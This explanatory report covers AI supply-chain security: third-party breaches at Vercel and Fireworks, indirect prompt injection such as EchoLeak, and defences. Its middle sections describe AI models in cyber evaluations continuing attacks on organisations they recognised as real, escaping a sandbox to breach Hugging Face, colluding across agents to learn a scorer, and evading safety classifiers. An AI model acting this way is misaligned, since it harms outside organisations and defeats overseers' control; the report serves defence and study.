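### Vercel and an employee's AI tool

A company can be exposed to a break-in at a supplier it has never hired. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach in April 2026 that began at Context.ai, a small company that offers an AI office suite. Context.ai said Vercel was not its customer. But at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*.

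The employee's click created an OAuth token, a string that a service such as Google issues so that an outside application can act in a user's account without knowing the password. Context.ai stored such tokens for its users. In March, an intruder entered Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment, apparently took the tokens, and used one of them to take over the employee's Google account at Vercel. The intruder then got into some of Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables.

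Vercel encrypts all of these variables in storage, but its staff systems could still read any that customers hadn't labeled as sensitive. The intruder went through the unlabeled variables, which, as with Cursor, included credentials for other systems. Vercel told the affected customers to replace those credentials.

The security firm Trend Micro traced the break-in at Context.ai to password-stealing malware in February. An employee had downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a news digest that is a weak source for this detail. According to the companies' own statements, a stronger source, Context.ai already knew about the March intrusion but learned only from Vercel's information and further investigation that the intruder had probably also taken tokens. If Context.ai had cancelled every token in March as a precaution, the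 one for Vercel might no longer have worked when the intruder tried it.

Vercel's administrators could have caught this, but its purchasing department could not, because there was no purchase. Context.ai noted that Vercel's Google settings appeared to let an employee grant such broad permissions. Google lets administrators restrict which outside applications may connect to staff accounts, and an approved list would have blocked the tool until someone had reviewed it. Vercel (2026) declared the incident closed on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

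### Claude Mythos and the contractor's access

A vendor can also lose control of its model through a partner. In April 2026, a small group used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had limited the model to selected companies and non-profits because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their existing access to reach the model, then let colleagues use it too.

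The group reportedly found the model by guessing its online address. They knew the naming format Anthropic had used for earlier models through data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The hacking group Lapsus$ allegedly took about 4 TB of data from Mercor after getting in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another group, TeamPCP, had compromised.

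If this account is right, the group got information from the Mercor breach and a login from the contractor. Neither would have been enough if Anthropic's service had checked, at each request, whether that account was allowed to use Mythos. An address that follows a naming pattern can't replace that check, because thousands of past and present workers may know the pattern.

The group reportedly asked only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting attention. The account describes people using the model, not copying its weights. It quotes no statement from Anthropic, so the details depend on Bloomberg's reporting, and Mercor's part is harder to verify than the contractor's.

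### What would have stopped the Fireworks intruder

In each case, one organisation depended on how well another guarded its access, and sometimes didn't know that the access existed. The risk adds up quickly. If a company has *n* partners and each has an independent probability *p* of a serious break-in during a year, the chance that at least one of them suffers a break-in is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If each of 20 partners has a 3% risk of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is 46%. A company with that many partners should therefore plan for one. Each of the defences below would have changed a different part of the Fireworks case.

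#### Narrow and short-lived keys

Under the principle of least privilege, a key opens only what its task requires. Uber's environment followed this principle, and the intruder got no further into Uber. Cursor's key was also narrow, since it could only read one bucket, but that bucket contained other keys. To know what a key exposes, a company has to include every credential stored behind it, then whatever those credentials open, and so on. At Cursor, this path led from the bucket to the staff tools, the marketplace and users' machines.

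Cursor would have benefited more from limiting what the credential could do at the marketplace. If the marketplace had required a second employee to approve each new build, the attacker could not have published the tampered extension with the stolen credential alone.

Short-lived keys expire before a thief can make much use of them. Suppose a thief copies a key at a random moment in its lifetime *L* and wants to use it after a delay *d*. The chance that the key still works is

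1 − *d*/*L*

or zero if *d* is longer than *L*. Wiz followed two stolen keys from the October wave. In both cases, someone tested the key within 30 minutes but waited days before using it in bulk, four days in one case and seven in the other. A key that lasts 90 days has a 96% chance of still working after four days, and a key that lasts one day has none. A one-hour key would still pass the 30-minute test half the time.

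Long-lived keys can keep working even after someone warns that they have leaked. In 2025, an employee of the AI company xAI left a key on a public website, giving anyone who found it access to at least 60 private models. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key still worked almost two months after a security firm alerted the employee.

Key expiry only stops a thief who copied a key and then lost access to the machines. An intruder who is still on Fireworks' machines can read each new key as it arrives. A thief may also use a lasting credential to request temporary ones. Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, citing the security firm CrowdStrike, describes a case from May 2026 in which an attacker did this. The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, so even a 15-minute key would have lasted long enough.

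#### Network restrictions

Cursor could have set its bucket to refuse any request that did not come from Fireworks' network addresses. This would have stopped the intruder from using a stolen key on a computer outside that network to copy the traces. In both of Wiz's cases, the thief first tested the stolen key from a home internet address.

The same rule might not have helped Uber. Its filing mentions data flows enabled by the compromise at the supplier, which suggests that the intruder may have worked through Fireworks' own systems. Requests from there would have come from an approved address. Network rules force a thief to work from inside the partner's network, where the partner might notice, but they also let through requests from anyone who has taken over the partner's staff's machines.

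#### Less stored data

Deleting old data would have limited every loss in this case. Any trace from 2025 was at least nine months old when the intruder copied Cursor's bucket. A 90-day limit would have removed most of the traces, and probably many of the credentials in them. Uber could have deleted each licence image once Fireworks had extracted the text, leaving only the current batch to steal. Notion deleted its files at Fireworks only after the intruder had copied them.

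Old sessions are still useful for training models, which gives companies a reason to keep them. Cursor users who left Privacy Mode off had allowed the company to train on theirs. But the training team could store those sessions where no outside supplier's key can access them.

#### Redacted traces

With redaction, a program scans each trace before storage and replaces anything that looks like a credential. This would have been the most valuable single defence in Cursor's case, because the intruder could not have moved from Cursor's bucket to its staff tools. The intruder would still have had users' coding sessions, but probably could not have published the extension.

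Many API keys are easy to find because they have a fixed prefix and length, but a password in the middle of a sentence is harder to find. Notion's transcripts had no authors' names, workspace numbers or tool output, but they still contained whatever users had typed, including any passwords. A company that finds a credential in its records should cancel it as well as delete it from the text, because deleting the text doesn't stop the credential from working.

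#### Behavioural alerts

Uber's alerts would have needed to check how the credentials were used, not only whether they were valid. Suppose Fireworks normally read 500 licences an hour and Uber set an alert for anything above 1,000. An intruder who stayed below that limit to avoid setting off the alert would have needed more than six days to copy 150,000 licences. Uber cut the connection two days after the theft, by which time the intruder would have copied at most 48,000.

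Small requests are much harder to catch. Google and Mandiant described thieves who tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alarm. A decoy credential can expose this testing. If Cursor had planted a fake key among its traces and set an alert for any attempt to use it, a thief who tried every key found there would have triggered the alert. At the speed Wiz observed, this might have happened within half an hour, before the intruder had gone through the staff tools.

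#### Rehearsed disconnection

All three customers cut Fireworks off too late to prevent the first theft. Fireworks found the intruder on 6 October, a day before the theft, but did not tell Uber until 9 October. Uber acted as soon as it heard. If Fireworks had warned Uber on 6 October and Uber had responded as quickly, the licences would not have been stolen. Contracts can set a deadline for such warnings.

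Early warnings also tend to understate the damage. Fireworks first reported no evidence of access to datasets, then found that the intruder had reached some. Notion first thought it had lost only test data. A customer that waits for a full account before disconnecting may wait weeks. Northflank, another platform in Wiz's count, gave its customers better advice on 30 October, telling them to assume every stored credential was compromised and to replace them all.

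Replacing every credential is hard to do without practice. Cursor revoked the right key but missed the credential that could publish extensions. In a rehearsal, staff would list every key the supplier holds and what each one can reach, cancel all the keys on a test system, and see what breaks. They would also learn whether the product can run without the supplier. Cursor moved its AI traffic elsewhere, but Notion had to switch off the feature that depended on Fireworks.

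A company can disconnect a supplier more easily when the supplier holds only data. OpenAI removed the analytics company Mixpanel from its services after a breach in November 2025 and ended the relationship, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. OpenAI found no effect on systems outside Mixpanel, so it did not have to trace stolen credentials.

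### RUSI's proposals for outside evaluators

Some partners need much deeper access than Fireworks had. Independent evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and some tests require access to the model's internals. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose a common way to manage the risk of giving such access. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part.

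The framework distinguishes three levels of access. An evaluator with black-box access can only send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the model's scores for possible next words. White-box access covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents.

Hurel and colleagues list seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of the model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access persistence, such as an account that stays open after an evaluator's job ends. In a matrix, they rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to the computing infrastructure. A developer can use these ratings to ask for stricter controls on evaluators who handle weights than on those who only send prompts.

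For each risk, the framework proposes technical, procedural or contractual measures and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. The measures follow familiar security principles, including least privilege, access that ends on a set date, and "assume breach", which means designing each system as though an intruder were already inside. Under these principles, Anthropic's contractor would have had access only to the models its work required, and only while the work lasted.

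Tight controls can also spoil an evaluation. Hurel and colleagues argue that developers now restrict access because nobody has mapped the risks properly, and that evaluators therefore lack the information they need. They want developers and evaluators to agree on names for the levels of access, adopt shared security standards, and revise both as new threats appear. Shared standards would help small evaluators most, since they could build one secure environment instead of one for each developer.

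The severity ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The framework also covers only closed models and outside evaluators, so it doesn't directly apply to a contractor like the one in the Mythos case or a supplier like Fireworks. RUSI published the framework in May 2026, five months before the Fireworks break-in. That incident supports treating stolen credentials as a separate risk. It also suggests a practical problem for evaluators, because the records of their tests may contain working keys, as Cursor's traces did.

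## What can go wrong when an AI agent works inside a partner's network?

An outsider can take over an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, as researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An agent can also go beyond its task with no outsider involved. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organisations during what their developers intended as simulations. Neither failure requires a stolen login like the one the intruder at Fireworks used.

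### How text can take over an agent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Suppose a company's agent processes invoices. Its prompt contains the company's instructions followed by the text of an invoice. If a supplier hides a sentence in the invoice telling the agent to approve payment, the model may obey it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and they call it indirect when the attacker can't talk to the agent and only writes something it will read later.

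*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent it by sending their own commands to the database separately from the form's contents, so that the database never runs the contents. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text before it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

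He compares the model to a confused deputy, a program with rights that someone without those rights induces to use them. The supplier can't approve payments, but the agent can. If *R*ₐ is the set of actions open to the agent and *R*ₛ the set open to the sender, a successful injection gives the sender the additional actions

*R*ₐ \ *R*ₛ

which means everything in *R*ₐ that is not in *R*ₛ. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. A language model can't reliably make that check, so David C calls it "inherently confusable".

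When a vendor's agent works in a customer's network, neither company sees the whole risk. The vendor has tested how well the model resists injected instructions, but doesn't know who can write to the customer's inboxes and shared folders. The customer knows who has that access, or can find out, but has to rely on the vendor's tests to judge the model's resistance.

### EchoLeak

Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and messages that the employee can open. In January 2025, the research team Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract some of this material by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which took its name from Aim Labs:

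1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot, phrased as if for a human reader.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and places confidential details inside a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software contacts that address automatically while displaying the answer, which delivers the details to the attacker.

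The employee didn't have to click on anything. Three safeguards failed. A classifier that looks for injected instructions let the email through, a filter for outside links missed the one used in the attack, and a list of approved web domains included a Microsoft service that would pass the request on. The more basic failure came earlier, when Copilot put a stranger's text and the company's confidential files into the same prompt.

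Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system, but it was a demonstration by researchers.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He attributes them to a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. That is difficult for agents in a partner's network, because companies usually deploy them to read internal files, handle outside messages and act on what they find.

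### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. In one, an email assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

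Unlike a real attacker, participants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that get one chance to influence the agent. They didn't test longer attacks, in which the attacker adapts to the agent's responses. They also found attack templates that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker who finds a good one can reuse it.

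The models in that competition date from 2025. The main evidence on 2026 models comes from the developers' own reports. VentureBeat published Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers OpenAI's.

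| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them | VentureBeat |
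| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks typed directly into the chat | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |

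These figures show how much the risk depends on the setting. A customer that reads only the coding result for Opus 4.6 would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a computer through its screen. The figures don't support a ranking of the companies, because the attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts differ.

The risk also depends on how many times an attacker tries. If attempts were independent, their risks would add up like the risks from several partners. With a 17.8% chance each time, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 95% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always. Anthropic measured a 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts, so the attempts weren't independent, and some scenarios presumably resisted nearly every attempt. An attacker can easily send 200 emails, so the success rate over many attempts is more useful to a customer than the rate for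 one.

The result for Opus 5 in the browser is a large improvement, but 129 scenarios can't show that the model is immune. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no successes about 5% of the time. An attacker may also not care which company they get into. At the 2.0% success rate that Gray Swan measured for 15 attempts, someone who made 15 attempts against each of 100 companies would have an 87% chance of getting into at least one, if the outcomes were independent.

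Evidence from real products should improve. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition now recurs, with rounds up to August 2026, and a bug bounty covers attacks on agents in production.

### When an agent goes beyond its task

Irregular, the security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well unreleased models can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical test, the model has to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three Claude models had instead entered the systems of three real organisations.

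Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, from three incidents, in which a model had attacked a real organisation. The earliest was in April. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day the review began, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the attacks.

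The failure was at the boundary between the test machines and the internet. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were online, and neither company knew. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of the environment, but by Anthropic's account no barrier separated them from the internet.

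The incidents developed differently:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company of the same name online. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but it continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Over about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Its reasoning had earlier noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that it was in a simulation.
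- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

Anthropic's count of three organisations apparently leaves out the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package.

The matching company name was an accident. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers normally check that a fictional name doesn't belong to anyone, but they missed this little-known domain. The instructions gave the model the correct internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run.

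Other developers had used the same environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Both companies, like Anthropic, blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software.

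It is less clear whether Google was affected. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having announced incidents. Irregular's report doesn't give a total, so the number of organisations affected across all its customers is unknown.

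A separate case shows that closing an accidental internet connection isn't enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where AISI had deliberately given it internet access. According to The Record, the model invented online identities, inserted harmful code into a real software project and sent phishing emails to its developers. AISI had intended the model to have the connection, but nothing effectively limited how the model used it.

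Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgement. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. It said the models had engaged in motivated reasoning by explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued a narrow goal recklessly.

To study what caused the July incidents, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The result makes training a plausible contributor to the incidents but doesn't establish their cause.

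For the tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its public products, and it says they would have stopped the attacks. But agents sometimes work around restrictions in everyday use too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that internal monitoring caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately.

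These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. At that rate, a company whose agents produced 100,000 completions a day could see up to ten attempts daily. An agent that can't open a file because a server is down may look for another way in, as the research model did when it couldn't reach its target.

### The breach of Hugging Face

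In a more serious incident that July, OpenAI's agents harmed a company outside the test. During a cybersecurity evaluation, they used a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment, whereas at Irregular the connection was already open. Over five days, they broke into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

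Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI announced this finding on 21 July.

The barriers between the agents failed as well. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

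A customer's agents could harm its partners in a similar way. Hugging Face couldn't set limits on agents it didn't know about. A supplier that lets a customer's network connect to its own would be even more exposed, because it already accepts traffic from the machines where the agents run.

### Who is responsible when two companies are involved

OpenAI supplied both the model and the test environment in the Hugging Face case, so responsibility for containing the agents was fairly clear, whereas at Irregular the companies had divided that responsibility.

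| | Claude at Irregular | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Mythos 5 at AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Operator of the test environment | Irregular | OpenAI | AISI |
| Boundary that failed | Internet access that neither company knew was on | Sandbox, and isolation between agents | Limits on the model's actions |
| First to report it | Anthropic, after its own review | Hugging Face | AISI |

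Anthropic wrote the prompt and supplied a model without its usual safeguards. Irregular designed the scenario, chose the company name and ran the network. A sealed network would have prevented the attacks, and a clear list of permitted targets or live monitoring might have. Each company can therefore point to a precaution that the other could have taken. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but who should compensate the victims depends on the law and the companies' contracts.

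The companies also describe the events differently. Irregular says the problem originated in a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents, each with its own scenario. Irregular may mean only the scenario with the matching company name, a scenario that several developers used. Security experts told The Record that Irregular's report left key questions unanswered.

Outsiders struggle to fill such gaps because the companies hold the evidence. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about which models and dates its review covered and whether it could confirm there were no other incidents.

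Suppose a vendor's agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. An outsider may have planted an instruction in a document, the hospital may have given the agent too much access, or the model may have used a destructive method to complete a harmless task. The vendor has the model's prompts and reasoning, while the hospital has the account and network traffic records, so neither can reliably determine the cause without the other's evidence.

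### Limiting what the agent can reach

The customer can give each agent its own account instead of letting it use an employee's. In EchoLeak, Copilot could read whatever the employee could. With separate accounts, the logs show which agent did what, and an administrator can disable an agent without locking out the employee. A separate account alone doesn't prevent an attack, because a manipulated agent still logs in with valid credentials. The Hugging Face breach is also a reason to restrict where agents can leave messages for one another.

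Least privilege limits the damage. If an attack succeeds with probability *a* and the agent can read *D* documents, the expected number exposed is at most

*E* = *aD*

If *a* is 2%, an agent that can read 100,000 documents exposes up to 2,000 on average, and one that can read 500 exposes up to 10. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better permission systems for agents third in importance, one place above confidential computing. But a general-purpose assistant is useful partly because employees don't know in advance which files it will need. The customer could grant access for one task at a time, although this would cause more delays and give administrators more work.

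David C recommends a stricter rule, which he credits to an exchange between Willison and another developer. When a model processes text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's. If the prompt contains text from *n* people with rights *R*₁ to *Rₙ*, the agent keeps only the rights that it shares with all of them:

*R* = *R*ₐ ∩ *R*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*

This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because an outside sender has no right to read internal files. Copilot could have summarised the email or searched the files, but not both in the same prompt. The rule would also stop the agent from using an internal price list to answer a customer's email, even if an employee asked it to.

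A less restrictive design separates the untrusted text from the commands. One model reads the invoice but has no tools, and it can return only fixed fields, such as the supplier's number and the amount. Ordinary code checks the fields and passes them to the program that makes payments, which never receives the invoice's text. A hidden instruction can't reach that program, but the attacker can still put a false amount in the invoice. The code therefore has to compare the fields with something the supplier can't change, such as the original order.

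Developers can also train models to resist injected instructions, and they can filter what the models read. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent, an early set of safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. These defenses are worthwhile but leave some risk. David C warns customers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and about filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

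An outbound allowlist lets the agent contact only approved addresses. If Irregular had enforced one at the network's edge, its customers' models could not have reached the real companies. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers permit only a connection to the model's own service by default, and require a configuration check before each evaluation. The model's access keys have to stay outside the test environment. Anthropic admits it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence.

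Allowlists fail when an approved service can relay data, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak. Coding agents pose a similar problem because they often need packages from a public registry. If the customer approves the registry's address, the agent may also be able to publish there, as Mythos 5 did. A read-only copy of the registry inside the network would provide the packages without that risk. These measures don't help if the agent finds an unknown flaw in the barrier, so Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real evaluation starts.

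The wording of the task can make an agent less likely to go beyond its permitted targets. Anthropic now tells testers to list the permitted targets and actions, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if someone misconfigures the network and leaves the agent without a rule to follow. Testers also have to confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its target often tries something else. These instructions take almost no effort to write, but they only work if the model obeys them, so the network also needs its own limits.

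### Approvals and shared logs

A company can require an employee to approve any action that it can't reverse, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider. Ordinary software should take the real recipient, amount or file directly from the command and show it on the approval screen. If the screen shows only the agent's description, a manipulated agent can describe a harmful action as routine. In the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues designed, the harmful action also resembled the agent's normal work, so even an accurate description might not look suspicious.

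Approval becomes less effective as requests multiply. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each of 200 requests a day needs 100 minutes and will probably start approving them without reading. If the company requires approval for fewer actions, it has to decide which ones are harmless. EchoLeak shows how difficult that can be, because Copilot caused an irreversible data leak just by answering a question.

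Logs help investigators find out what happened if both companies can read them. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Failed tool calls are especially useful because an attacker may need several tries. The vendor and the customer could label every record with a shared task number and store copies where the agent can't alter them. These logs would contain confidential text and possibly passwords, as Cursor's traces did, so the companies should remove credentials before storing the logs.

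Incidents are hard to find in the logs of cyber tests because, as Irregular points out, those logs are full of attacks that the model was supposed to carry out. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of real incidents and wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. Across Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would probably catch all six incidents but also raise about 1,410 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 240 would be real.

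The monitor needs information about which targets are permitted. Anthropic asks testers to provide this and to end any run that goes outside the limits. Anthropic's own classifier can block an action before the agent carries it out. In a customer's network, a false alarm would interrupt real work, so the customer has to decide which tasks the monitor may stop without approval.

### Government guidance, and agents near machinery

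The NCSC advises designing systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. David C says developers should expect that a successful injection could be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. They should therefore put most of their effort into fixed limits that don't depend on a language model, then make attacks harder and monitor for them. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may not have a good use for a language model. His article is guidance, not regulation, but it follows the structure of a European technical standard on AI security.

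The consequences can be physical in industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published joint principles for using AI in these systems. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks, consider whether AI suits the task, set rules for governing and testing it, keep humans overseeing it, and make sure the system can fail safely. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

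A water company could apply this by sending a copy of its sensor readings to an agent through a one-way link. The agent could recommend a change in pressure, and an operator would decide whether to make it. A safety device with no connection to the agent would keep the pressure within limits whatever the operator did. If a contractor planted an instruction in a maintenance report, the agent could at worst make a bad recommendation.

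The one-way link also prevents the agent from responding to a fault within seconds, which may be why the company wanted the agent. Human oversight weakens too if the operators come to accept every recommendation. The company would need to have them run the plant without the agent occasionally so they can still recognise bad advice and take over when the agent fails.

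## When do data centres and staff abroad become hostages?

Data centres and staff abroad become hostages when someone who can harm them threatens to do so unless their owner or employer gives something up. The host state can harm them, and so can any of its enemies whose missiles can reach the site. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Iran's military has also threatened Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi data centre that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

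### How hostages work

The classic account is *The Diplomacy of Violence*, by the economist Thomas Schelling. It distinguishes brute force, taking what you want, from coercion, making someone give it to you. Schelling writes that hostages represent "the power to hurt in its purest form". Harming them gains the captor nothing directly, so they are useful only for changing what someone else does. Genghis Khan made captives, including children and elderly fathers, march ahead of his army so that they would be the first victims of any resistance.

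Applied to a data centre, Schelling's account gives four conditions:

- The captor can reach the site. A host state can send police to the gate, and a hostile neighbour can send drones.
- Losing the site would hurt the owner.
- The owner believes the captor would carry out the threat.
- The owner also believes that complying will keep the site safe. If the captor is going to destroy it anyway, the owner has no reason to give in.

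Captors can misjudge how much losing a hostage would hurt the other side. Friedman recounts in *The Hostage Problem* that John Marshal gave King Stephen of England his son William to guarantee a surrender, then broke the agreement and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it. A company that expects to replace its chips next year anyway might similarly defy a host's threat against them.

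Hostages can also make an agreement possible. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) notes that ancient rulers exchanged hostages when they didn't trust each other and no court could enforce their promises. Williamson (1983) applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments*, observing that credible threats and credible commitments both appear mainly where someone has made an irreversible, specialised investment. One side makes a threat to gain an advantage over a rival, while both sides make commitments to protect a relationship. A data centre is this kind of investment because its owner can't move the building or its grid connection.

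A critic commenting on Williamson on an economics wiki objects that captors will do whatever benefits them most when the time comes. A good test of any threat is therefore whether the captor would benefit from carrying it out, so the captor's gains and losses matter as much as the owner's.

### Hostages, targets, stolen property and dependence

People often call any exposed asset a hostage, but the defences differ according to what the other side wants.

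| Situation | What the other side does | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Hostage | Threatens the data centre and offers to spare it | A concession from the owner or the owner's government |
| Military target | Destroys the data centre | To stop the work done there |
| Stolen property | Takes the chips or the model | To use them |
| Ordinary dependence | Supplies power, land or permits | Payment under the contract |

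The same data centre can move from one row to another. A host that supplies electricity has an ordinary commercial relationship with the owner until it threatens to cut the power over an unrelated dispute. Schelling similarly distinguishes killing people because they are in the way, which is brute force, from killing some of them to make the rest obey, which is coercion, although the victims suffer the same harm.

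### What an owner would concede

Suppose a company would lose *L* = $8 billion if the host state seized its data centre, and it puts the chance of seizure at *p* = 20% if it refuses a demand. If conceding would remove the danger, the company should be willing to concede up to

*C* = *pL* = 0.2 × $8 billion = $1.6 billion

The concession could be money, a cheaper service, access to a newer model or the removal of a safeguard, as long as the company values it at less than $1.6 billion.

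A loss of $8 billion is realistic for a fairly modest site. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life. Stargate UAE is planned to have ten times that capacity.

The company would concede less if it expected the host to come back with another demand. If a chance *q* of seizure remains after it concedes, the limit becomes

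*C* = (*p* − *q*)*L*

With *q* at 5%, the company would concede at most $1.2 billion.

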